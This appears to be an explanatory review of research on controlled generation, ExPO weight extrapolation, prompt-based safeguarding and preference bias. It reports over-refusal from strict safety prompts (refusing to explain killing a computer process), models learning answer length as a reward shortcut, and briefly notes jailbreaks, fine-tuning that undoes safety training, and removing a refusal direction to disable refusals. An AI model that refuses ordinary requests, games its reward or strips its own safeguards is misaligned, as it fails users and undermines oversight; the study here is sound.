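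GeLaTo handles lists of keywords, each in any of its inflected forms. Its successor Ctrl-G, from Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, accepts any rule that a finite automaton can check. An automaton reads tokens from left to right and moves between a limited number of states. To require the phrase "gets cold", it needs one state for "nothing yet", one for "just read *gets*" and one for "phrase found". Developers can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", and use them for word counts or for filling gaps in a text. If z is the stand-in's hidden state and s the automaton's, the program computes

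R(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(w | z′) × R(z′, s′)

where the sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and token w, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading w. At the end of the text, R is 1 if the automaton accepts it and 0 otherwise.

A tool can guarantee compliance just by banning tokens that would make the constraint impossible to meet, but probabilities help it write a sensible sentence. When the task was to write a sentence ending "in the park", a tool that only banned tokens wrote nonsense and then added the phrase, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

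These are the published results on CommonGen's development set, all starting from GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Required words included | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| NADO | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| DiNADO, merged version | 98.5% | 34.3 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 34.0 |

The middle column makes the learned methods look better than they are, because a sentence fails if it is missing even one required word. When Zhang and colleagues re-measured NADO, only 88.8% of its sentences contained every required word.

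Ctrl-G's most practical test was story editing, which meant continuing a story or filling a gap in it while using given phrases, keeping to a given length, or both. Ctrl-G ran on TULU2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and met the requirements every time. GPT-4 met them 57% of the time when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. Human judges, who did not know the requirements, rated GPT-4 higher for continuations (4.40 out of 5, against 4.08) and Ctrl-G higher for insertions (3.67 against 3.44).

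The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. For each test, Zhang and colleagues drew 128 drafts from each model and kept the most probable one. Software can check a phrase or a word count instantly, so discarding the drafts that broke the rules would probably have raised GPT-4's success rate a lot.

Exact control takes extra computing. With five keywords and its best settings, GeLaTo took about 128 seconds per sentence, compared with 34 for fine-tuned GPT-2 using the same search. GeLaTo's computation can double with each added keyword. Ctrl-G's time per token grows with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text. Ctrl-G also needs a separate stand-in for each language model. The one for TULU2 had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 million samples.

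A more basic limit is that no simple automaton can recognise whether a text is polite or safe. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) keeps the hidden Markov model but uses it to predict qualities of meaning, such as toxicity, instead of checking rules. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) builds a stand-in that also draws on the language model's internal state. Ctrl-G also has uses beyond prose. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses it during reinforcement learning to make a model try chosen patterns of reasoning.

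### How well models follow instructions without this help

These control methods are worth using only if asking the model isn't enough. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT and several open models with smaller models trained for each task, using ten benchmarks covering five tasks, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*.

ChatGPT did well when the requirements were loose. It included 97.3% of the required keywords, and its stories were more coherent and less repetitive than those GPT-2 produced with various decoding methods. Its explanations of answers to commonsense questions helped another model about as much as the best human-written explanations did.

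ChatGPT did badly at counting words. It was asked to finish a sentence with an exact number of words, between two and ten, and to end on a given word. It got the count right 41% of the time, compared with 64% for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered ChatGPT's score to 37%. ChatGPT was also far behind a small specialised model at rephrasing a sentence to match another sentence's grammar. The specialised models had trained on these tasks and ChatGPT had not, so the results show the limits of prompting more than those of large models.

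Creative writing sometimes requires counting syllables, as in a sonnet, where each line needs ten or eleven. ChatGPT produced the requested number of syllables 37% of the time, while a GPT-2 model that Yufei Tian, Peng and others had trained for song lyrics did so nearly 90% of the time.

Newer models still fail to follow some rules of this kind. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) notes that leading models fell well short on length benchmarks, and proposes having the model include a visible countdown as it writes. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints and did worse on new ones.

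*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models instructions that included a rule against using a certain letter, and all of them sometimes broke that rule. Claude 4.7 Opus had 72 genuine failures and GPT-5.5 had eight. Another 50 of GPT-5.5's recorded failures were refusals that used the forbidden letter while explaining that the task was impossible. The results show that a plain instruction still doesn't guarantee compliance, but they can't show how much models have improved since ChatGPT, because they are counts rather than rates and the 2023 study did not test this rule.

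## Aligning language models with human preferences

Decoding methods like NADO steer a model while it writes. Preference training changes the weights instead, so the model needs no steering afterwards, but it takes a lot of computing. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO commonly requires four or eight high-end GPUs. ExPO, short for model extrapolation, improves the results of preference training with little extra computing. Chujie Zheng worked on it with Peng while visiting UCLA from Tsinghua University. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) first presented it in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. The final version of the paper is titled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025).

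### How ExPO works

ExPO starts from two versions of one model: the SFT checkpoint, with weights θ₀, and the model after preference training, with weights θ₁. The new weights are

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

where α sets how far to go. Suppose one weight is 0.500 before preference training and 0.502 after it. With α = 2.5, ExPO adds another 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.005, which gives 0.507. It treats every weight in the model this way, with the same α, and involves no further training.

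The idea came from the opposite operation, averaging. Averaging the weights of an SFT checkpoint and its preference-trained successor usually gives a model of in-between quality. Zheng and colleagues therefore supposed that the preference-trained model might itself be an average of the SFT checkpoint and some better model. That better model would have to lie further along the line from the SFT checkpoint through the preference-trained one.

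Their justification is a first-order argument. Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, and let Δθ be the change θ₁ − θ₀. Over a short enough distance a curve is nearly straight, so

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω is the direction in which quality rises fastest. If it points even partly along Δθ, the last term is positive and the new model is better. So ExPO helps whenever training stopped short of the best point on the line. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, because the reward signal is noisy and preference training usually penalises moving far from the SFT checkpoint. That penalty also keeps Δθ small, which the approximation requires.

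The argument does not determine α, so the team chose it by trial. They used a reward model to score the extrapolated model's answers to held-out prompts, and kept the α with the highest average score. In one case, an α of 2 was much better than no extrapolation, while 4 was worse than none. They then tried 1, 3 and 2.5, and settled on 2.5. Each trial took about five minutes on one GPU. The search matters because quality evidently falls steeply once α is too large.

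### The test on a 7B model

The main experiment used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 labelled the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint with DPO for different fractions of the full run, then applied ExPO to each resulting model.

They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

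| Share of full training | Win rate, before → after ExPO | Length-controlled win rate, before → after ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

With a fifth of the training, ExPO brought the length-controlled win rate to 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for full training and 20.2% for full training followed by ExPO. This took about 3 GPU hours, 2.5 for training and 0.5 for finding α, while full training took 12.

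This is an impressive result, but it is the best of the four stopping points tested. After 5%, 10% or 40% of the training, ExPO still left the model below the fully trained one once length was taken into account. The reduction from 12 GPU hours to 3 assumes that a developer already knows to stop at 20%, and finding that out would use up some of the hours saved. Small differences between training runs can also move these scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the peak at 20% is luck.

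The best α was 8 after 10% of the training, 2.5 after 20%, 0.5 after 40% and 0.3 after all of it. This fits the idea that the less a model has trained, the further its weights can usefully move along the line. But α = 8 means moving the weights nine times as far as training did. An argument about small steps gives little support for a move that large, so the evidence for such values comes from the experiment.

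### Twelve public models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to twelve models that other groups had already trained with either DPO or RLHF, ranging from 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. The largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 (from 21.2% to 25.7%), and the smallest was 0.3 points. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so any one of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all twelve models improved by chance.

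The gains on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, were mostly small. The largest fell from 0.66 in the 2024 version of the paper to 0.37 in the final one because one model's score before ExPO had changed. The team tried values of α only up to 0.5 for these models, and seven of the twelve did best at that limit, so a wider search might have found larger gains.

The choice of models was limited by what developers release. Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen came without their SFT checkpoints, so only the companies that trained them could apply ExPO to them.

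### What else ExPO amplifies

ExPO extends every change that preference training made, including unwanted ones. The clearest example is length. In UltraFeedback the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers rather than better ones. After 40% of the training, even a small α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in their scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that by then the model had learned length as a shortcut. The same thing happened, and the gain from ExPO shrank, when they used 20% of the data but raised the learning rate or repeated the data more times.

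Length also explains part of the gains on the twelve public models. ExPO raised their plain win rate by an average of 4.4 points, but their length-controlled win rate by only 2.1.

ExPO also needs the right pair of models. Extrapolating between two SFT models built on different base models made the result collapse. Answers got worse when extrapolating from a base model past its SFT version, or between two models that developers had trained separately. Zheng and colleagues think the line between such models doesn't point towards better answers. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports gains from extrapolating at the SFT stage, so failure at that stage may not be general.

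Another drawback is the alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks caused by preference training. In the 2024 version, Peng and her co-authors reported that ExPO slightly raised the twelve models' average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that it generally left their abilities intact. But in the final version they report that ExPO can increase the tax, though usually by less for models that have already finished preference training.

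In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied both averaging and extrapolation in sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that a merged model's text can break down in places even when its overall performance appears to improve. A benchmark that gives each answer a single score could easily miss this, and so could the reward model that picks α.

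Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested extrapolation on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They were interested in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In ExPO's terms, α = 0.5 cut accuracy on difficult mathematics problems from 56% to 34%, and α = 1 cut it to under 1%. Calibration on a broad knowledge test also steadily worsened, as the model stayed confident while its accuracy fell.

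These results look bad for ExPO, but Hu and colleagues measured the change from the original pre-trained model rather than from an SFT checkpoint. That change includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so it is probably much larger. Zheng and colleagues had already warned against extrapolating from a base model, and the Gemma experiment supports that warning. It doesn't show what ExPO does to calibration when it starts from an SFT checkpoint.

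### Preferred answers and safe answers

"Alignment" in this work means only producing chat answers that automatic judges prefer. In the 7B test, GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged the results, and α was chosen using a reward model. Length-controlled AlpacaEval rankings correlate at 0.98 with rankings from a large public site where people vote on answers, which is some reason to trust the judge. But a model that people like may also help someone build a weapon, and neither AlpacaEval nor MT-Bench is designed to test for that.

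Other groups have tested related methods for safety, with mixed results. *PEO* (2025) extrapolates along separate directions for helpfulness and harmlessness, but moving further along one made the model worse at the other. UltraFeedback-style training mostly rewards helpful answers, so ordinary ExPO could plausibly make a model less safe.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *LoX*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then split the resulting change in each weight matrix into components. They extended only the six strongest, which they had found were enough to retain the effect of the safety training. They wanted to protect the model from later fine-tuning, which can undo safety training even when the new data look harmless. After fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions, the unmodified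 model complied with 52% of harmful requests and the modified one with 7%. After fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, the rates were 63% and 9%.

Perin and colleagues show that extrapolation can strengthen safety when safety was part of the training. But they used a different method from ExPO, on a model that was not among Zheng's twelve. There seems to be no published test of whether ExPO made those twelve models more or less willing to help with harmful requests.

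### Why the line is straight

Newer work applies extrapolation to a different kind of training, in which a program checks whether a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems are correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, recorded weights throughout such training and found that most moved in nearly straight lines. By extrapolating the weights and periodically returning to real training, they matched the results of ordinary training 6.1 times faster.

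Wang and colleagues also tested whether the paths look straight only because the weights barely move. Weights that changed by more than 5% still followed nearly straight lines, as did weights in a run with a much higher learning rate. They attribute the straightness to noise in the reward, which obscures rare patterns, so the model moves steadily towards the common ones. If preference training behaves similarly, this would help explain why ExPO works at distances where an argument that assumes small steps is weak. But preference training uses a different reward, and quality may not keep rising along a path even if it is straight.

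ExPO uses only the models from the start and end of training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) instead fits a line to all the checkpoints saved early in training, which should filter out some of the noise in any single checkpoint.

### "Weak-to-strong" and the change of title

In the paper's 2024 title, *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, "weak-to-strong" meant getting a stronger model from two weaker ones. The 2025 title dropped the phrase, which already had another meaning in AI safety. In OpenAI's December 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels data and a stronger model trains on the labels. The strong model often ends up better than its supervisor, as the abstract of *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* also explains. OpenAI studied this as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they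 are.

ExPO has no supervisor of this kind. It starts with two models that are the same size and differ only in training, and uses arithmetic on their weights to produce a third, stronger model. Its success is therefore not evidence that people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

### Safety prompts

Developers can also make a model safer without changing its weights by adding a safety prompt, which might tell it to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), Chujie Zheng, Fan Yin, Peng and others studied how such prompts work.

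Safety prompts might help a model recognise harmful requests. To test this, the team wrote matched sets of harmful and harmless questions and ran them through eight open chat models, with and without safety prompts. A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called internal representations. The team took the representation at the end of each request and reduced these representations to the few directions along which they varied most.

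Harmful and harmless questions were already in separate regions without a safety prompt, so the models could tell them apart. Adding a safety prompt moved both kinds in a similar direction, towards the region where models tend to refuse. The prompt therefore makes a model more inclined to refuse in general, but not much better at choosing what to refuse. This is why a model with a strict safety prompt may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

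The team's method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains the prompt to move the two kinds of request in opposite directions. It starts from a handwritten prompt and turns each token into its embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents that token. Training can then adjust these numbers freely, while the model's weights stay fixed. Let r be how far a request's representation lies in the refusal direction with the new prompt, and r₀ the same measure with the original one. The main part of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

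−log σ(r − r₀) for a harmful request, and −log σ(r₀ − r) for a harmless one

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls when harmful requests move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it. A similar term acts on the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another discourages movement in all other directions, to protect the quality of ordinary answers.

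The optimised prompts protected the eight models better than the handwritten ones against harmful requests from other datasets and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying. The models' general performance did not decline. However, these are open models from 2023 and early 2024, and the training questions were short and clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Requests that depend on context, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, are harder to classify.

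Optimising a handwritten prompt also makes it unreadable, because its adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to words. A defence that relies on a refusal direction is weak against someone who has the model's weights. Perin and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that removing a single direction can stop a model from refusing at all.

### Whose preferences

RLCD (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2024) produces preference data without human labels. A model answers each request twice, once with a prompt that encourages following a principle such as harmlessness and once with one that encourages breaking it. RLCD treats the first answer as preferred. Models trained on this data did better on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines than models trained on pairs of ordinary answers that another model had judged.

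However, a single principle may not suit every country. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,342 questions covering 50 countries to test whether models respect local customs and laws. The team used DPO to train a model that beat GPT-4o on this benchmark, though they designed the training data for the same qualities the benchmark measures.

Preferences can also carry societal bias into a model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (October 2025), Zefan Cai, Haoyi Qiu, Peng and others traced gender and ethnic bias in video generators from human preference data through reward models to the finished videos. They found that preference training strengthened the bias and made it more consistent throughout a video. Extrapolating such a model would probably strengthen the bias further, by the same reasoning that applies to length.
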